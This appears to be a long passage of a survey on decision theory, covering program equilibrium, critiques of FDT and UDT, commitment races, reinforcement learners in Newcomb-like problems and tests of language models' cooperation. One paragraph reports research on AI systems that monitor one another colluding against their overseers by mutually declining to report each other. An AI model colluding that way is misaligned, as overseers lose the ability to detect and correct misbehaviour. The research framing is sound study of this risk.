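A program could also run the opponent's code and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever stops. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

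When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. Each player's chain averages 1/ε runs, or 10 if ε is 0.1.

Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector's average payoff is

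5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

She would have got 3 by cooperating, so always defecting leaves her worse off when ε is below one half. At ε = 0.1, she averages 1.4 by defecting.

Occasional defection is a greater threat with these payoffs. If ε is 0.4 and the opponent defects at random one time in six, Oesterheld's program cooperates 90% of the time, and the opponent averages about 3.02, slightly more than by always cooperating. ε must be at most one third to make every such mixture unprofitable. The problem does not arise with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, where any ε up to two thirds is low enough.

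Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each level of simulation corresponds to an earlier round. The method works less well with more than two players, because a program that had to simulate two opponents, each of which simulated two more, might never finish.

A program that relies on proof can also cooperate with one that relies on simulation. If arithmetic proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's program, because it copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε even with an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot must be changed slightly to accept opponents that defect against an unconditional defector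 with probability 1 − ε. Players therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, although none of these programs can cooperate with one that accepts only exact copies of itself.

### What does this show about causal decision theory?

A player who follows CDT has no difficulty choosing a program like these, because her submission causes the opponent's reply. Suppose she thinks that the opponent has submitted FairBot with probability p and an unconditional cooperator otherwise. The programs she might submit are worth

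always defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

FairBot: 3

PrudentBot: 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p

PrudentBot does better than the unconditional defector whenever p is above zero, and better than FairBot whenever p is below one. CDT therefore recommends choosing a conditional cooperator, for the same reason it recommends committing to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast.

The theories disagree when an agent has to choose after the other player has its code. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their moves at the same time, so neither printout affects the other. By CDT's reasoning, the second program should print "defect" and get 5, since the first will cooperate anyway.

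Critch replies that it is logically impossible for a program to defect against FairBot and get 5, because FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that the other program will cooperate. A causal theorist can accept this and still hold FairBot's move fixed when she compares her options, as she does with a perfect predictor's forecast or a twin's choice. FairBot is therefore a precise example of the dispute, but it doesn't settle it.

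An agent that reasons this way will do badly when others can read its code. If it holds FairBot's reply fixed and defects, FairBot can't prove that it cooperates, so FairBot defects too and both get 1. A program from a 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell does better. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's, and Oesterheld lists it among the programs that cooperate with FairBot. Its reasoning resembles an ADT agent's.

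What CDT recommends also depends on how the opponent reads the code. An agent facing Oesterheld's simulation-based program may itself be the simulation, as in the game with Omega's coin. If it cares about the real player's payoff, it should cooperate when its probability of being the simulation is above 40%, because cooperating raises that payoff by at least 3 if it is the simulation and lowers it by at most 2 if it is real. With ε at 0.1, there are on average 0.9 simulated runs for each real one, which suggests a probability of about 47%. A CDT agent that reasons this way cooperates with a program that simulates it but defects against one that proves theorems about it.

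Critch concludes that classical game theory and CDT are inadequate for describing how algorithms that can read each other's code will compete. This goes too far for the question of which program a player should submit, because program equilibrium is itself an application of classical game theory. It is more plausible for agents that must decide while others are reading their code, although causal theorists can still give their usual reply there. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* asks whether its results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answers "no, not yet", mainly because a perfectly reliable exchange of code is so artificial.

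### More than one equilibrium

When agents show each other their code, cooperation becomes possible but isn't guaranteed. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by replacing hers.

Duclaux and colleagues examined a library of eight programs, including a bounded FairBot, its reverse, several programs based on simulation, and the two unconditional ones. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and let players choose programs at random. The equilibria fell into three groups. Everyone cooperates and gets 2 in the first group, and everyone defects and gets 0 in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18 and average 1.5 each. The bounded FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it at least one time in nine.

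Simulations tested which equilibrium a population might reach when programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With a library that lacked PrudentBot, every randomly drawn population ended in full cooperation. Unconditional cooperators often survived alongside the bounded FairBot, as one would expect without PrudentBot. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. These results make cooperation look easier to reach than the list of equilibria does, but they depend on which programs the library contains.

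Mutual cooperation is also an unusually simple goal in the prisoner's dilemma, because it gives both players the same payoff and both prefer it to mutual defection. In other games, players may prefer different equilibria, and even with programs like FairBot they still have to bargain over which one to choose. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of three programs that must divide a prize by majority agreement or lose it. Being able to read each other's code does not determine which division they should accept.

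### Partial transparency and collusion

Agents rarely have each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a probability for each opponent it might be facing. A cautious version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. Unlike FairBot, this program can be exploited, since the real opponent may not be one of those it counted.

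Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces. In one set of experiments, the information came from how the programs behaved against various opponents. With a threshold of 0.8, all equilibria at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty before they cooperated needed complete transparency.

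To gain from seeing each other's code, players need information that would change if the program's move changed. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original game, however much other information the players have. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. For example, if a player can only test the other's program on certain inputs, the other can submit one that cooperates on those inputs and defects on the rest. One-boxers make a similar distinction between a predictor who models the agent's reasoning and an observer who only sees the colour of her eyes.

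Greater transparency is not always desirable, because cooperation between the players can harm other people. Duclaux and colleagues consider safety arrangements in which AI systems evaluate or challenge one another. If each system would benefit from reporting the other, but both prefer that neither does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion against their overseers. The overseers may then want to limit what the systems can learn about each other. So far the evidence that transparency increases collusion comes from small libraries of simple programs. The researchers expect the same effect in advanced language models, but they did not test any.

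## When do one-boxing theories give costly or implausible advice?

FDT and UDT tell an agent to follow the policy that looked best in advance, even when she can see that following it will now leave her worse off. She gives up $100 in Nesov's game with Omega and $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Critics have described cases where the loss is so large that the advice looks absurd. UDT can also do badly when the agent can predict the predictor. She works out the forecast, treats it as settled, and takes both boxes as a CDT agent would.

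### A bomb in the box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in the left box only if he expected her to take the right one. He erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and he left a note saying that he expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

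CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take the bomb, because it compares policies without assuming that the bomb is there. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing $1 billion. The average costs of the two policies are

taking the left box: 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁵

taking the right box: about $100

An agent who would take the left box almost always finds it empty and pays nothing. FDT therefore recommends taking it unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. The advice depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If he erred more than once in ten million cases, an agent who considers her death as bad as losing $1 billion should take the right box.

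MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act will bring should take the act with the highest utility. FDT violates the principle, and he considers its advice in such cases much worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends. He adds that his argument works equally well with near-certainty, in case nobody should ever be completely certain.

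Abram Demski replies to the critique that we should judge a theory by the utility it yields according to the prior that defines the problem. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who takes the left box will do better than someone who takes the right. He compares an agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who accepted a bet at those odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. But the gambler can do nothing once the dice have fallen, whereas this agent can still save her life by paying $100.

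Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should then assess agents over everything that could happen to them, including all the cases in which the left box is empty. MacAskill asks what someone should do once she is looking at the bomb, and a causal theorist won't accept that the answer depends on how rarely people get there. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) stresses that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. This does not remove the disagreement, because MacAskill's predictor simulates the agent and he still rejects the advice.

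Another objection is that judging choices by the prior makes an agent ignore what she has learned. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, but she should obviously eat hummus. Demski answers that a policy can make her choice depend on what she finds out, and that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer.

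MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent sees, and one of his readers pointed out that this matters. If the simulated agent sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when it holds a bomb. The simulated agent then takes the left box, so the real agent will see a bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake. If she does see one, UDT tells her to pay the $100 for the right box.

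If the simulated agent sees a bomb, an agent looking at one can't tell whether she is simulated or real. The same reader thinks this version reveals a limitation of UDT. Someone who cares only about herself would reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is simulated, since the simulation is about to end, and that the left box will kill her if she is real. She should therefore take the right box. UDT can't represent such selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The reader thinks humans plausibly have such values, but sees no reason to build them into an AI. Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before opening her eyes, but agreed that without that commitment, taking the right box would be rational.

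MacAskill would keep CDT and use it to assess characters as well as acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be a cooperative person, because other people may respond to a person's character. Demski replies that agents who follow CDT or EDT would choose to switch to FDT for many later problems, whereas agents who follow FDT would choose to keep it. Causal theorists can answer, as before, that this choice does not show how an agent who has not bound herself should act.

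### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives an example of someone who refuses to pay $1 to escape ruin, which makes much the same point as the bomb case. It also includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

A reader answered that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer is fallible. By the same calculation as for mechanical blackmail, if ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only when the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz accepted that the error rate matters, and asked whether the reader denied that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. FDT's defenders can't deny that, so the troubling cases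 are still possible, though the reply shows that they are rarer.

In Schwarz's next example, a man is deciding whether to have children, who he knows would make him miserable. He follows FDT and has reason to believe that his father followed it too and faced the same choice. He greatly prefers a miserable life to never having existed. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well have had none, so FDT recommends that he have them.

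To illustrate, let a happy life be worth 100 to him, a miserable life 60, and never having existed 0. Let q be the probability that his father's choice came from the same decision function, and suppose that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. FDT assigns these values:

having children: 60

not having children: 100 × (1 − q)

It recommends having children if q is above 40%. A CDT agent takes his own existence as given, has no children, and has a life worth 100.

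This happens because an FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT gave a different answer to everyone who uses it, including the father. Schwarz asks why the man shouldn't instead suppose that he himself is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. Under that supposition, his father's choice could stay the same. But a twin's choice in the prisoner's dilemma might stay the same too, and cooperation between twins is one of FDT's main attractions. Updateless CDT has this limitation, since it one-boxes but defects against a twin.

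One reader of the post objected that the story leads to an infinite regress. If each father had children only because he would otherwise not have existed, the first had no reason to start. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and that this belief could be false. Another reader thought it unfair to compare the theories on this problem, because a CDT agent who stays childless has a happy life, while an FDT agent who did so would never have existed. This defence is awkward for one-boxers, since two-boxers give much the same defence in Newcomb's problem when they say they were never offered the million.

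Schwarz also doubts that FDT gives definite advice, because it requires the agent to suppose that a function has an output it does not have. Mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept everything that follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that approach, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's beliefs under the supposition would also violate the laws of probability, because she would still be certain of axioms that imply the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether she should hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

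In response to a similar complaint from MacAskill, Demski points to logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything that follows from known facts. He concedes that it has so far produced something closer to EDT than to FDT. He would consider the problem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. EDT, for example, has trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove what they will do. Schwarz denies that CDT shares the problem. In CDT, he says, working out what would happen if someone took one box means considering a possible situation in which her decision function tells her to do so.

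MacAskill also questions whether there is any fact about which function a physical device computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would leave it out. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means the opposite in that country, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. FDT's advice could therefore depend on how someone interprets the predictor's symbols. Demski admits that this is a big challenge but thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which organisms are suffering.

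Schwarz proposes keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. Concern for others can make her cooperate, just as pride protects her from blackmail. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences adds them together. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she is silent too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT recommends it unless she is certain that her twin will confess.

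One reader objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for achieving them. The reader compared decision problems to the small tests programmers run on their code and claimed that FDT passes all of them. Schwarz replied that someone must decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

Giving a CDT agent different desires does not always make it act like an FDT agent. A sufficiently proud agent refuses to pay even a blackmailer who sends the same letter to everyone, whereas an FDT agent who cares only about money pays. Schwarz also concedes that his caring CDT agent would still two-box, though he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

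### When the agent can predict the predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem usually knows more about the agent than she knows about it. Gary Drescher described a version, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power. Before choosing, she runs the predictor's program and learns its forecast. The contents of the opaque box now seem settled, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can work out in general terms that she will reason like this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and her extra computing power costs her $999,000.

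*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) shows how this can happen to a proof-based UDT agent, the kind that ADT describes, in a model that it credits to Slepnev. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then for proofs of $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing, and takes the first act for which it finds one. It searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but it checks proofs only up to a fixed length. The reasoning goes as follows:

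1. The predictor's search is finite, so arithmetic can prove its result by following it step by step.
2. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the agent proves that the box is full and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. It therefore two-boxes.
3. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent proves that the box is empty and that two-boxing yields $1,000. It can't prove that either act yields more, so it two-boxes again.
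4. The predictor can prove all this, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

If the agent and the predictor exchange formal systems and search limits, the agent does well. Because the agent's search is now finite, set theory can prove that it one-boxes if and only if arithmetic proves that it does. The predictor also fills the box if and only if arithmetic proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box.

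The agent succeeds when its axioms allow it to trust the predictor's proofs. In the first case, it can calculate the forecast but can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. A commenter suggested that two-boxing might then be right, but still found it worrying that the agent can prove that one-boxing yields nothing and can't prove that it yields a million. Choosing a policy, as UDT 1.1 does, isn't enough to solve the problem, because the agent learns the forecast by thinking rather than by observation and may already know it when comparing policies.

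Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy before it has done much thinking. The agent uses a logical inductor, a program whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve the longer it runs. It runs the inductor briefly, then uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy for acting on the better beliefs it will have later. A weaker predictor can follow this short calculation, so its forecast depends on the policy. The agent does not yet know the forecast when it chooses, and it can see that one-boxing is the better policy. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the agent can one-box with a probability slightly above 95%.

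Demski calls this "just a dirty trick" because it does not explain how early the agent should choose. The agent already knows the forecast if it waits too long, but may adopt a foolish policy if it chooses too soon, while its beliefs are still chaotic. Martín Soto argued in a later comment that no general rule can resolve this, because the agent would have to know in advance which information to ignore.

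Demski also thinks that the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields nothing, it would cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield nothing. By Löb's theorem, as with the $5 and $10 bills, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields nothing, and it stays put. Demski and Garrabrant later discussed occasional random acts as a remedy for spurious proofs, but in this problem the random acts help to create one. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the result. Demski had not checked his proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

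### Who commits first?

Being the better predictor can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game from Slepnev in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person, who can't simulate it but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. She expects it to foresee her choice and settle for what is left, so she writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

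The following table shows the payoffs for three of the possible numbers, with the row player's first.

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 5 | Other writes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $5 | $1, $9 |
| Write 5 | $5, $1 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| Write 9 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Suppose a player can be sure of $5 by writing 5. If she commits to 9 instead, she gets $9 if the other player foresees this and gives in, and nothing otherwise. Committing is better if the other player's probability of giving in is above 5/9, or about 56%. If both players think this likely, both write 9 and get nothing.

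*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalises the difficulty. It concerns agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, and so do not care whether someone created their options maliciously. Such agents give in when another agent has made a commitment they can't change, so each has a reason to commit as soon as possible. Commitments made too soon can be disastrous, and Kokotajlo fears that this could happen with advanced AI systems that can modify themselves.

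A player can commit first without acting first. In Slepnev's game, the players could write their numbers at the same moment, and the person would still have the advantage, because the agent's choice depends on a prediction of her choice, while she decides without working out what the agent will do. A player can therefore gain by refusing to think about the other player, but she may then fail to notice that the other is just as stubborn.

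UDT doesn't end the race, because when two UDT agents meet, each has in effect already committed based on her prior. If each is initially more than 5/9 confident that the other will give in, both ask for $9. The agents could avoid this by learning more about each other before they choose their policies, but an agent who does so may adapt to a rival who did not.

An agent can make greedy demands unprofitable by sometimes refusing them. Suppose that when she foresees a demand for $9, she writes 1 or 5 with equal probability. Anyone who demands $9 then gets $4.50 on average, less than the $5 available by asking for 5. Her refusals cost her an average of $0.50 each time she faces such a demand. UDT can still recommend this policy if it deters enough people, just as it recommends that Alice retaliate against Bob.

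This policy assumes that $5 each is the right division, but neither FDT nor UDT provides a way to determine which division is right. Equal shares are an obvious choice when the players are in the same position. When they differ in what they need, what they contributed or what they could get elsewhere, they may disagree about what share is fair. If both refuse to accept less than they think is fair, they can still end up with nothing.

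## What happens when programs, learning systems and language models face these problems?

The agents discussed so far are ideal reasoners who do whatever their theory recommends. Programmers and researchers have also tested real programs on similar problems, first in tournaments and later with systems that learn or that reason in ordinary language. The programs' success often depended more on their opponents and on what they could find out than on any decision theory.

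### Two tournaments between programs

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament run by a member called AlexMennen, according to *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. It played every other program once. Mutual defection gave each program 1 point, and a lone cooperator got nothing. Mutual cooperation must have given each program 2 points, because the three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points against 20 opponents.

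The top three programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner was biased towards defecting. Glass sees this as evidence that the attempts to analyse code had failed badly, but luck also played a part. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner had only the third-best average, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh. The program with the best average, 37.08, defected against everyone except unconditional cooperators. It waited nine seconds before each defection, so that programs trying to simulate it might run out of time. The program with the second-best average had never cooperated in the original tournament.

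Defectors did well because many entries were easy to exploit. One program never cooperated, and all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a simple program that always defects. Entrants had to write in Scheme, which few of them seemed to know well. The tournament therefore shows how hard it is to write a good conditional cooperator, but it isn't evidence against the proof that two FairBots cooperate.

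In the 2014 tournament, eleven programs instead played matches of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could simulate their opponents but not read their code. After every program had played every other, the organiser eliminated the lower-scoring half, and repeated this until one program won or several tied. In 963 of 1,000 such tournaments, the same three programs tied for first place after cooperating with one another throughout the final. They used simulations to find out whether an opponent would punish defection, and cooperated if it would. The program that always defected never got past the first stage.

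A CDT agent would cooperate in this game too, since defecting in one round causes the opponent to retaliate in later ones, so the results are little evidence for or against one-boxing. The scoring also gave entrants a reason to harm their rivals. One entrant noticed that an opponent had given up 2 points to make him lose 5, which makes sense for someone who wants to finish first but not for someone who only wants points.

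### What a learner can settle on

None of these programs improved with experience between tournaments. In reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, receives rewards, and comes to favour the acts that bring higher rewards. A value-based learner estimates the average reward for each act and usually chooses the act with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested basic learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They learned to take the act with the highest expected utility, and the paper suggested trying techniques from causal decision theory where this behaviour is undesirable.

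*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result that is less encouraging for one-boxers. It covers environments that respond to the learner's policy, including the probability that the learner chooses each act. In these environments, a value-based learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every act the policy ever chooses is optimal given how the environment responds to that policy.

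A small version of Newcomb's problem shows why the best-paid policy can fail this test. Suppose the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 when it is full. The predictor knows the learner's probability of one-boxing, p, and fills the box with that probability. She can't foresee how the learner's random choice will turn out in a particular round. On average, the two acts pay

one-boxing: 10p

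two-boxing: 10p + 1

Two-boxing pays $1 more whatever p is, so the learner two-boxes increasingly often, and the opaque box is full less often as a result. If the learner keeps experimenting enough to one-box 5% of the time, one-boxing pays $0.50 on average and two-boxing $1.50, so it averages $1.45 a round. It would average $9.55 if it one-boxed 95% of the time, but one-boxing would then pay $9.50 on average and two-boxing $10.50, so it would start to two-box more often.

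Always one-boxing pays $10 and always two-boxing pays $1, but of these two policies only two-boxing is ratifiable. The learner ends up two-boxing, as CDT recommends, although it has no model of causes. It compares the two acts under its current policy and doesn't account for the fact that both pay more when it one-boxes more often.

If the predictor could instead foresee each choice, including the random ones, the box would be full whenever the learner one-boxed and empty whenever it two-boxed. One-boxing would then pay $10 and two-boxing $1, so the learner would learn to one-box. Whether trial and error favours one-boxing therefore depends on whether the predictor forecasts the act itself or only its probability.

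A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus with free travel, the city the learner visits less often always looks better, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting. But they also proved that in some cases a learner normally can't converge to such a policy, so its behaviour keeps changing indefinitely.

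These results apply to learners that estimate the value of individual acts. In the example above, a learner could instead try one-boxing 5% of the time for a while, then 95%, and compare its total earnings. It would find that the second policy pays more.

### Comparing policies by their worst case

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that does compare whole policies, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also consider a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. Like the cautious version of the box buyer, it works out each policy's average reward under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy for which this average is highest.

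Suppose one lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone may be changing the probabilities each round, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second lever because it pays out at least 40% of the time, compared with at least 30% for the first. A Bayesian agent might choose either lever, depending on its prior. One that considers all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also choose the second.

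The agent also learns from observations in an unusual way. When it rules out a possible course of events, it keeps the value it had expected from that course as a constant in its later calculations. This helps keep its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, which is also the aim of UDT.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer gets 10 or 0 and a two-boxer gets 11 or 1. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, p, and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

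10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Always one-boxing earns 20α − 11 more on average than always two-boxing, where α is the predictor's accuracy, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the expected amount.

This shows that the program works, but the agent did not learn to one-box. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say there is nothing to learn in this setting. Because nothing is unknown, judging policies by their worst case also makes no difference. Any agent that compared policies by expected reward, as a UDT agent does, would make the same choice. They compare the result with what CDT would advise, not with the earnings of another learner.

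In another experiment, the agent did have to learn. One lever gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in "risky" worlds the better lever could also bring a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent that knew how common risky worlds were did equally well, but one that believed only 1% of worlds were risky had a rate of 65%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically lost 39.6 in expected reward compared with the best policy because of its caution, while a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs lost 0.4. Such caution protects an agent whose beliefs are badly wrong, but the experiment had no predictor, so it doesn't bear on one-boxing.

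### What language models say they prefer

The decision theory a language model favours when asked need not reflect how well it reasons. A model may endorse one-boxing but be unable to work out what EDT recommends in an unfamiliar case, or it may work this out correctly and still prefer CDT. How much it would earn depends on the predictors and players it meets, as well as on its preference and skill.

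In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors compiled a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems to test language models. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), Oesterheld's team was the first to establish that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT, and Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

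This could be because better reasoning leads to EDT, as one-boxers might argue, or because more capable models were trained differently, which may have affected their opinions as well as their abilities. A general leaning towards EDT also doesn't specifically support TDT or UDT. To tell whether models favour EDT or FDT, one would have to ask about cases where the two theories disagree, such as the termite letter.

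### Does being told of a similarity lead to cooperation?

Kundu and colleagues tested what language models choose in a game like the twin prisoner's dilemma. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and recorded ten choices at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

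Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten choices, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. With only ten choices per level, small differences between models mean little, but the difference between always defecting and always cooperating is clear.

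The models' written reasoning fits this pattern of cooperation, though it may not reveal what actually produced the choices. Another language model searched the reasoning for 17 predefined kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, the models argued more often that similar reasoners would choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT does.

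Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and most often assumed that it would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a similarity score of b, cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so a model should cooperate when b is above 1/3. If the model instead assumes that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, the threshold is 5/7, as it was for the twins. So even for an agent that follows EDT, the right choice depends on this assumption as well as the score.

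Kundu and colleagues propose a new kind of equilibrium to describe this reasoning. In a "similarity equilibrium", unlike a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching to another strategy assumes that each of the others will switch with her with probability b. With the same payoffs, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

If b is at least one half, a player who switches from cooperation to defection expects no more than the 3 she already gets, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If b is above one third, mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because switching to cooperation is worth more than the 1 she gets from mutual defection. At b = 0 the definition of equilibrium is the same as Nash's, and at b = 1 the players must use whichever shared strategy is best for them.

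Whether the score was meaningful had less effect on the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues also calculated similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and science. The choice of test had little or no effect on cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to random scores. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read each other's reasoning and rated the similarity themselves, their ratings were consistently high.

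An EDT agent should cooperate only if the score is evidence of what the other player will do, and a random number isn't evidence of that. Some of this cooperation therefore looks more like a response to the suggestion of similarity than like sound evidential reasoning. Cooperating can also lower a model's payoff. If GPT 5.4 mini is paired with one of the six models that cooperate when told they are 90% similar to the other player, and both are told this, GPT 5.4 mini gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Two of the cooperative models would get 3 each.

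### Writing programs and strategies for others to read

Language models can also write the kind of program that competed in 2013. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could interpret such programs. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly for 88% of the strategies after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and for 84% after they replaced every name with a meaningless string.

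This tests the model's reading skill. The task is easier than FairBot's because the model only had to follow a program's behaviour against a fixed opponent.

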